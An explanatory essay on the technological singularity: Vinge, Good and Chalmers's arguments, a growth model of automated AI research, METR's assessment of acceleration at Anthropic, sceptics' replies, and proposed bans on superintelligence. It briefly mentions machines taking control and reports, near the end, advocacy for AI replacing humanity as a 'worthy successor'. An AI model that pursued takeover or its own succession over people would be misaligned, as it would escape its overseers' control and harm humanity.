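# The technological singularity: whether to pursue it, and whether to ban AI in favour of simulated intelligence

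## What the singularity, superintelligence and a ban on AI mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines drive progress so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer what follows. Most people who expect a singularity think it will come through artificial intelligence (AI), once AI systems are good enough to design better ones. The idea raises the questions of whether humanity should aim for a singularity, and whether governments should ban the AI that would lead to one while allowing systems that do narrow jobs or only simulate intelligence.

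A person's view of the singularity does not settle their view of a ban on AI. Someone who fears the singularity might still oppose a ban because they think no ban could hold. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that popularised the term, comes close to that position. Someone who looks forward to the singularity might still want a ban until researchers know how to survive it.

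For decades, the debate over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, was mostly among novelists, philosophers and a few computer scientists. In September 2026 legislators joined them. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that there were now bills to ban superintelligence in both Britain and the United States. Neither bill has its government's support. Meanwhile, companies are trying to build superintelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was starting to aim for it, and later that year Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

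### Three meanings of "singularity"

Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a quantity grows beyond every finite limit. The function y = 1/x has one at zero. As x falls from 1 to 0.1 to 0.001, y rises from 1 to 10 to 1,000, and the function has no value at zero. Astrophysicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole. Its use for human history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased him as saying that ever faster progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity", past which human affairs could not continue as before.

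People now use "the singularity" for three different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, separated them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, and complained that people kept mixing them together.

One claim about the singularity is that technological progress steadily accelerates. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Kurzweil (2005) starts from the observation that technology speeds up its own development. He estimates that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every ten years, so that the twenty-first century will hold about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Ten years at twice the pace of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times, make 20,460 years. Using the pace at the start of each decade instead halves the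 total, so the figure is rough. Kurzweil grants that growth rates stay finite, and that the curve only looks vertical to people who have not merged with their technology. A singularity of this kind is a stretch of a smooth curve, so one can put a date on it. His is around 2045, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*.

For Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, the singularity is a horizon beyond which people cannot forecast events. Human forecasts assume that humans are the most intelligent agents, so once something more intelligent drives events, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, he argued, you must play as well as it does. But a spectator who cannot predict any of its moves can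 still bet safely on who will win. The singularity likewise makes the course of events harder to predict than the outcome, and much of the disagreement over whether superintelligence would kill everyone is about whether anyone can predict the outcome.

The remaining sense of the singularity, an intelligence explosion, is a mechanism. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave it its standard form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention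 people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good still held that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he thought it would more likely than not arrive before 2000. Turing had already said in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control, a remark that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, set beside Good's first sketch of the explosion in 1959.

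Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of the three claims support one another but the strong versions contradict one another. Someone who extends today's trends to 2099 assumes that progress will keep its old pace after superhuman minds take it over, but an intelligence explosion would speed it up. They also assume that an ordinary human can see that far ahead, which the horizon claim rules out.

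From here on, *singularity* has a sense close to Vinge's, the point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer. *Intelligence explosion* means the process that is supposed to lead there. The two need separate names because policy may treat them differently. Acceleration that people can still steer is a poor reason for a ban, and an intelligence explosion might stop before progress became too fast to foresee or steer. There may also be more than one way to reach a singularity. Vinge listed four: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do the same, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely much easier than building a mind from nothing. If he was right, a law against AI alone would leave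 some of these possibilities open. He also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years away.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, and it can be superhuman at them. Deep Blue, for example, beat the best chess player alive but could do nothing else.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most cognitive tasks. A system would qualify if it could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and fix its software about as well as a competent employee, and could learn a new desk job when given one. Superintelligence combines the breadth of AGI with the superhuman skill that the computer Deep Blue had only in chess. A single system that was better than any human at chemistry, law, military planning and persuasion would be an example.

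Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could surpass human minds. It could be of human quality but run faster, perhaps a million times faster, or it could be of a better kind. He suggested that even if a dog's mind ran at enormous speed, a thousand years of its thoughts might not add up to one human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was based on a mind that is only faster.

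Lawmakers define superintelligence differently. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the American bill's definition includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI as defined above. The British definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), depends on what a system could do to state authorities, regardless of its test scores. Everyday usage is looser still. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence". Under that usage, a ban on superintelligence would cover all AI, including simple tools such as spam filters.

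Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps without human approval. For example, software that manages a household's bills could list what is due, prepare each payment and wait for a click, or, if fully autonomous, make the payments itself and move savings to cover them. All three versions may need nearly the same intelligence, so a rule about capability and a rule about autonomy would cover different systems. Tool AI refers to systems that may be powerful but pursue no goals on their own; people decide and act on the output. "Simulated intelligence" has no settled meaning in policy. Philosophers use it to ask whether a machine that performs intelligently understands anything, which is a separate question from how much the machine can do.

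Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Twenty thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 58 days to reach 10^26. Legislators like to use compute as a threshold because a regulator can estimate it from the chips and the running time, before anyone has tested the model. But a developer with better methods gets a more capable model from the same compute.

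### Bans, moratoria and pauses

Proposals to ban AI differ in what they would ban. A ban on all AI would prohibit even chess programs and software that reads medical scans, and almost no current proposal goes that far. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the American sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, draw the line at "one type of AI". The British bill would likewise ban superintelligence, though it would also let the government monitor and restrict its ingredients.

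A ban on AGI would apply at an earlier stage than a ban on superintelligence, stopping even systems no cleverer than a competent person. The reason for wanting this is that, by Good's argument, an AI that can do AI research as well as a human researcher might already be enough to start an intelligence explosion. People who would ban only superintelligence have to believe that developers could build AGI and then stop. Whether they could depends on how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence, a question that recurs in arguments about a ban.

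Proposals also differ in how long they would last. A ban has no end date, a moratorium lasts until stated conditions are met, and a pause lasts for a short or fixed time. The American bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a halt to the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times calls the halt a pause and Mondaq calls it a moratorium, which fits better because the halt depends on a condition and has no fixed end date. These differences determine who must act. A pause expires unless somebody renews it. Those who want to resume development under a ban must get the law repealed, while under a moratorium they must wait for the condition to be met, which gives great power to whoever judges whether it has been.

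### Prohibition before the bills

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin among the Machines" by the English writer Samuel Butler, under the pen name Cellarius. Butler predicted that machines would succeed humanity as master of the earth and demanded "war to the death" against every machine of every sort, a passage reprinted in Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*. In *Erewhon*, the satirical novel of 1872 that grew out of the article, he imagined a country that had acted on this advice. Some four centuries before the narrator arrives, a professor has convinced the Erewhonians that machines will supplant them. They destroy every machine that has not been in use for more than 271 years, a figure they reach by a series of compromises, and forbid all further invention. The figure is a joke, but any ban on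 machines must specify which ones it covers, and where it draws the line will depend partly on bargaining, as it would with a compute threshold.

Laws banning AI were already familiar in science fiction when Vinge wrote, but he thought they would fail in real life. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else achieves it first.

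In Wired (2000), Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made a call for "relinquishment" that technologists had to answer. He wanted to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. He rejected emigration to space because it would leave most people behind and might take the danger along, and he rejected defensive shields because they would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against.

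Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, which the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons later extended. The United States reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but little to copy, so whoever creates them arms their own enemies. The parallel suits software well but is weaker commercially, as Joy admitted, because robots have a vast civilian market and germ weapons have none. The harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it would be to check that everyone had kept the promise, and inspections would intrude on privacy and trade secrets on an unprecedented scale.

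Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's fear but disagreed with his remedy. He thought the question was how broadly to relinquish technology. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, would have given up all modern technology. Joy, as Kurzweil read him, would give up broad fields, which Kurzweil thought would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. Kurzweil would accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. Max More, a philosopher who favours radical technological progress, was harsher. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* he called Joy's plan a utopian fantasy that coercion would turn into a dystopia, and pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect.

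In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), Michael Dertouzos thought it arrogant to suppose that human logic could anticipate the effects of what people do. But if nobody can foresee the consequences, that is as much a reason against building the machines as against stopping.

Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, objected that Joy had ignored the role of society. In the 1950s enthusiasts had promised a nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties greatly slowed the industry. Brown and Duguid also wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability or linguistic competence of a five-year-old. That claim is now out of date, since AI systems write commercial software. Their argument that a warning can prevent what it predicts, because people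 act on it, still holds. On that view, a campaign for a ban is one of the ordinary ways a society slows a technology down.

Two later appeals made narrower demands. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence alone. The Statement's scope is closer to the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil would accept than to what Joy proposed, though Kurzweil looks forward to the technology it would prohibit.

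## How AI that improves AI could produce a singularity

A ban on superintelligence matters most if superintelligence could arrive quickly, and the main reason to expect that is Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Good described it in only a few sentences. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated it as a series of premises, so that critics can identify which one they think is false.

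### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. AI++ is superintelligence by another name. The definitions met a complaint about an earlier talk, when the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) objected that he refused to explain any of the three terms. His argument runs:

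1. Unless something gets in the way (a "defeater"), people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So AI++ will come, unless a defeater prevents it.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so a close enough emulation of it would be intelligent. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it by design.

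The second premise depends on how people create AI. If they use a method that they can easily improve, the same method will soon give them AI+. Human reproduction makes intelligent beings but is not such a method, because parents cannot choose to have a child 10 per cent cleverer than the last. Training a model on data is a better candidate, because developers can use more data, more chips and better algorithms.

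For the third premise, suppose each system can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 50 generations, the latest system is about 117 times as intelligent as the first, on whatever scale the 10 per cent refers to. Growth at this rate requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, no system is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Most of the serious dispute about the intelligence explosion is about the assumption of proportionate gains.

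Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war, an asteroid or a shortage of resources. Others are motives, since people may not want to build AI+, or AI+ may not want to build a successor. Deliberate prevention is also a defeater, so someone can accept all of Chalmers's premises and still think a ban would work. Chalmers separately considers the possibility that intelligence has a ceiling or that returns diminish, either of which would make a premise false.

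He was cautious about dates, saying that "before long" could mean centuries and "soon after" could mean decades. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) pointed out that on this timescale nobody now alive would see superintelligence, and that it is only as likely as the absence of defeaters. Economists have since taken up the question of timing, using an equation to study it.

### The growth model

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use a formula that economists developed to study innovation:

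dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find once the easy ones are gone. At β = 0, a research team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

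While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. From the formula, the growth rate of A, its percentage improvement per year, is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises and progress keeps accelerating. If λ is smaller, progress continues but slows down. If they are equal, A grows exponentially at a steady rate.

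If β = 1, then each time A doubles, the team has to add twice as much to it per year to keep the same percentage growth. The doubled software supplies twice the effort. With λ = 1.2, the team needs only about 1.78 times the effort, so growth speeds up and each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. With λ = 0.8, it needs about 2.38 times the effort, so growth slows and each doubling takes about 15 per cent more time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the doubling times are as follows.

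| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1.0 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| 20th doubling | 13 days | 6 months | 7 years |
| First 20 doublings together | 3.6 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Twenty doublings make a millionfold improvement. With λ = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first, or just under four years. This is a mathematical singularity. Nobody expects software of infinite quality, so the formula must stop describing the world before that point. A modest difference in λ still determines whether a millionfold improvement takes four years or half a century.

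The real values are uncertain. Chan and colleagues take theirs from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9. All three are above the threshold of 1, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of them extend below it. Using the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and a first doubling of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. With the same numbers, the formula reaches infinity about two months later.

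These estimates may be too high. They come from years in which computing power grew quickly alongside research effort, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may be due to the growth in computing power. They also estimate the number of researchers by counting people who published papers, which is a crude measure. But they leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which could make them too low. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same formula and concludes that returns might be high enough but that the evidence is inconclusive.

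Theory also supports a lower estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, follows the economists' convention that λ is at most 1, because adding researchers at the same moment should not make each of them more productive. This convention rules out the example with λ = 1.2 and any explosion at β = 1. An explosion would require β below 1, meaning that ideas get harder to find more slowly.

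### What the model leaves out

The formula's only input is research effort, but AI research also needs chips, on which researchers run experiments to learn which ideas work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI systems as capable as experts cost no more to run than today's systems. But these researchers would have to share the same chips, so they could not all run experiments at once.

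How much this matters depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs to be informative, which no one has established. If they must, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot cause an explosion. If researchers can instead learn from small experiments and extrapolate, it might. Training data could also run short. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028, and Chan and colleagues see synthetic data and automatic checking as a way around this mainly in fields such as mathematics and coding. In biology, feedback comes from laboratories and is slow.

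Some of the work of improving AI is physical. New chips need factories that take years to build, so most models of a fast explosion are about software. Some work may also resist automation. If a tenth of the research process still takes people as long as before, then even infinitely fast AI on the rest makes the whole process only ten times faster. This limits the explosion until someone automates the last tenth.

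Ord objects that the formula treats improvement as continuous, whereas a new model has to exist before it can help build the next one, and the largest training runs now take three months or more. He shows that growth reaches a mathematical singularity only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each round takes at least some minimum time, however short, only finitely many improvements fit before any given date, so growth stays finite no matter how large each improvement is. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people in this process, settle at a fast exponential rate, and then level off when it reached some limit in the hardware, algorithms or data.

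This rules out infinitely fast progress but leaves most of the worry. The sense of singularity that matters for policy is progress too fast for people to foresee or steer, and ten times today's pace might be enough for that. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, examined the ways an acceleration could stall, including shortages of data, training chips and experiments. Its researchers did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

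### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

An assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026 is the closest look outsiders have had at the feedback loop. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff interviewed about 15 key employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the company's own analyses. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) reproduces the main conclusions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

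Measured on an index that merges many tests into one score, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed how uncertain that share was.

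Anthropic's employees think the effect on their own work is much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, they estimated they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. METR gave these answers little weight, because people answered quickly and because a faster employee does not make a company faster by the same factor. The gap between 12 and 2 is also roughly what one would expect if something other than staff time, such as chips or the length of training runs, were limiting progress.

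There are other reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, and METR acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Whether progress has doubled also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a steady rate on the usual Elo rating while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, and neither scale is the true one. Finally, Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could show competitors how to go faster.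 He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Doubling the pace is not the same as an explosion, and people still choose the goals. METR heard that AI mainly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own, though it saw signs that this would soon change. Similarly, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is far behind them in judging which goals to pursue. That gap may be closing, since by Anthropic's figures the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues, who cite those figures, think that the gains are not yet large enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but that newer systems are probably approaching that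 level. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

Five days after the assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The threshold can be met by either observed or expected acceleration. Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not claim to have observed an acceleration of that size in current models. Its statement is therefore a forecast by the people with the best data. They also have a commercial interest in how powerful their products look, although saying they had met a safety threshold would be an unusual way to advertise.

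Outside the AI companies, the gains are smaller. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with data on which AI tools they used. They compared matched developers before and after they adopted each kind of tool. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But according to MIT Sloan's summary, the developers started only about 50 per cent more projects and published only about 30 per cent more releases. App stores received more new apps, but people did not use apps any more than before.

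The economists attribute this to the slowest step in a chain of work, which limits the speed of the whole chain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that the two are poor substitutes and that human effort becomes scarce when AI effort is plentiful. In a textbook formula with that elasticity, where the two count equally at the start, unlimited AI effort with no more human effort raises output by only 26 per cent.

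It is unclear whether this applies to an AI laboratory. A laboratory can use a better training method without needing customers, and it can test changes to a model automatically, but it still needs people to review, decide and coordinate, as any software firm does. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examined this question after Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Eight times the code means much less than eight times the research, but he found that AI had still more than doubled a researcher's output, on standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagreed.

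### Doubts that a singularity can happen

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed case against an abrupt transformation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and the spread of those products through society, and argue that the later stages have their own speed limits. Factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years, until owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers around it. Institutions in fields such as medicine and criminal justice adopt new systems slowly, with good reason, because errors there do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might speed up AI research, and note that developers already rely heavily on it, but they expect its role to keep growing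 gradually, without a moment at which self-improvement takes off.

The study of GitHub developers fits this account well. METR's assessment fits less well, because the acceleration at Anthropic did not depend on anyone outside the company adopting anything. Both sides could be right for a while, with AI methods advancing quickly inside a few laboratories while hospitals and courts change at their usual speed. That would do little to ease the fear behind the bills, which is about what a superintelligent system might do, because a system that acts for itself does not have to wait for hospitals to buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people decide how much power a system gets, however intelligent it is, and that firms have strong reasons to keep control.

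Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who thought machine minds possible in principle, called the singularity an urban legend in a 2015 essay for the website Edge. He did not rule it out, but he thought it was remote and a distraction from a danger already present, which was that people would hand decisions to machines that understand very little and forget how to make those decisions themselves. AI systems have become far more competent since he wrote, which weakens his view that superintelligence is remote. His worry about misplaced trust still applies, since people are more likely to stop checking a system that is usually right.

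The computer scientist Mark Bishop went further and argued that the singularity cannot happen. In his view, computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight, and cannot gain them by running better programs. He argues that because people have all three, a person working with a computer will always be able to do more than the computer alone. But the growth model requires only research output, so a system that finds better training methods raises A whether or not it understands what it is doing. To rule out the explosion, Bishop would have to show that some necessary step of AI research depends on a capacity that computers cannot have. The best candidate for such a step is choosing worthwhile goals, where Claude still lags, but developers are trying to improve this ability.

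### What this means for a ban

If Bishop is right, superintelligence cannot exist, and a ban on it would do no harm if it covered nothing else. But a definition that includes systems matching human performance, like the one in the American bill, would cover useful products. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a ban would do some harm and prevent little, and governments would do better to regulate particular uses of AI and make institutions harder to damage. Dennett's worry is a reason to regulate what people may delegate to machines, including machines that a ban on superintelligence would not cover.

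If λ is below β, there would be no explosion, but developers might still reach superintelligence more slowly by adding chips and people. Legislators would then have time to watch AGI at work before deciding whether to forbid the next stage. If λ is above β, a law that takes effect only when superintelligence is near may come too late, because Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that progress becomes ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation. A ban would have to stop the automation of AI research itself, or at least limit its speed.

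Nobody outside the companies can yet tell which case holds. Ord adds that growth observed over a limited period cannot show whether a process will explode, because that depends on how it behaves later. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Ord suggests that governments require them to report how long each trip round the loop takes. Both figures would narrow the uncertainty and help legislators, whether they favour a ban or think the singularity is a legend.

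## The case for reaching the singularity

People who want a singularity hope it will end disease and ageing, make everyone rich, or start a civilisation that spreads beyond the Earth. In 2024 Sam Altman promised a repaired climate, a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter on Stellenbosch University's website, sets out to test his claims. Most of these hopes assume that a lack of intelligence is the obstacle, which is truer of some problems than others.

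### Disease and ageing

About 62 million people die each year, mostly of diseases that become common with age, such as heart disease and cancer. A treatment that slowed ageing itself could therefore save more lives than a cure for any one disease. Such a treatment may well be possible, because mammals do not all age at the same speed. A mouse is old at three, while the naked mole-rat, a rodent not much bigger, can live past thirty. But this is a reason to want a singularity only if medicine is held back by a lack of intelligence, and if systems short of superintelligence could not supply it.

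The best evidence that machines can supply it comes from mathematics in autumn 2026. On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, followed in November, also with the help of AI.

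Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, has gone further than most AI-discovered drugs. On 9 September 2026 the company announced that the first patient had received it in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that regulators normally require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Finding the drug faster would not have shortened that time. A treatment for ageing would take even longer to test, unless regulators accepted an early sign, such as a change in the blood, as proof that people would live longer.

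AI could still help a great deal. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a system that could pick candidates with an even chance of success would yield five times as many treatments from the same number of trials. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen accepts that science depends on observations, some of which take a long time. He expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks, partly because robots could gather data faster, but he also expects new ones to replace them.

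### Economic growth

The world economy doubles every 23 years if it grows at 3 per cent a year, roughly its recent rate. At 30 per cent it would double in less than three years, and after 25 years it would be about 700 times its present size.

The argument that AI could cause such a jump is that it could replace labour. A company can buy more machines, but the number of workers hardly changes, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less than the one before. If machines could do everything workers do, this limit would disappear. Suppose such machines produce goods worth their own cost every year, and their owners spend 30 per cent of the output on more machines. The stock of machines then grows by 30 per cent a year, minus the share that wears out, and output grows with it.

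This works only if machines can do every job, including the physical ones, and if land, energy and raw materials do not run short. Until then, the jobs that still need people limit how fast the economy can grow. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers' output of code rose more than their releases of software, as one would expect while such jobs remain.

Growth would also have to reach people. If machines did most work more cheaply than workers could, wages might fall while the owners of the machines grew rich, and everyone else would depend on tax-funded support or on owning a share of the machines. World output is already about 14,000 dollars a year per person, more than ten times what it takes to escape extreme poverty, yet hundreds of millions of people remain extremely poor. A larger economy would make helping them more affordable, but people would still have to choose to do it.

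### Protection against other catastrophes

Humanity could destroy much of what it values without AI, through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis that breaks speakers' opinions on AI risk into chains of premises, five speakers argue that AI can extend human intelligence to problems now beyond it, and that it is therefore more likely to prevent self-destruction than to cause it.

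The conclusion follows only if superintelligence would add less danger than it removed. Nielsen doubts this. He worries about what he calls recipes for ruin, simple instructions, cheap to follow, that would let a small group do catastrophic damage, and he thinks superintelligence would greatly speed up their discovery. Perfect obedience would not solve the problem, because a system controlled by a doomsday cult would do what the cult wanted. Knowledge of viruses helps people design both vaccines and weapons. It is unclear whether defence would keep up, and the answer probably differs for each technology.

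Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), written against that year's call for a prohibition, argues that if bad superintelligence is coming, only good superintelligence can stop it, much as antivirus software stops viruses and nuclear deterrence prevents attack. Of the claimed benefits of superintelligence, this one most clearly requires it, but it is worth having only if somebody else builds a dangerous system first. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case that a ban would fail. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also poor, because deterrence works by threatening an enemy who wants to survive, and a machine might not care whether it survives.

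### A far larger future

If ten billion people were alive at any time and each lived eighty years, 125 trillion people would live over a million years, about a thousand times as many as have ever been born. Settling other stars would multiply that number. For anyone who thinks that future people matter as much as present ones, and that their lives would probably be good, almost everything of value is in the future. Some people conclude that humanity should hurry to build machines that could take life beyond the Earth.

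The 125 trillion future people, however, could exist without a singularity, as long as the planet stays habitable and humanity does not destroy itself. Settling other stars might well require superintelligent machines, but they need not arrive soon. Even if the goal is to colonise as much of the universe as possible, slowing AI down would lose at worst a few of the billions of galaxies each year, according to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The philosopher Nick Bostrom has formally analysed the losses from delay, but the size of the future is, on its own, a better argument for survival than for speed.

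### The claim that humanity ought to build its successors

Some people want the singularity for the sake of the machines. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so good that people would want it to replace them. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that if AI could carry it much further than humanity can and have better experiences than any human, people should let it. In an October 2026 post reproduced in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program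 that starts a computer's main software, and many readers took Musk to mean that humanity would have done its job.

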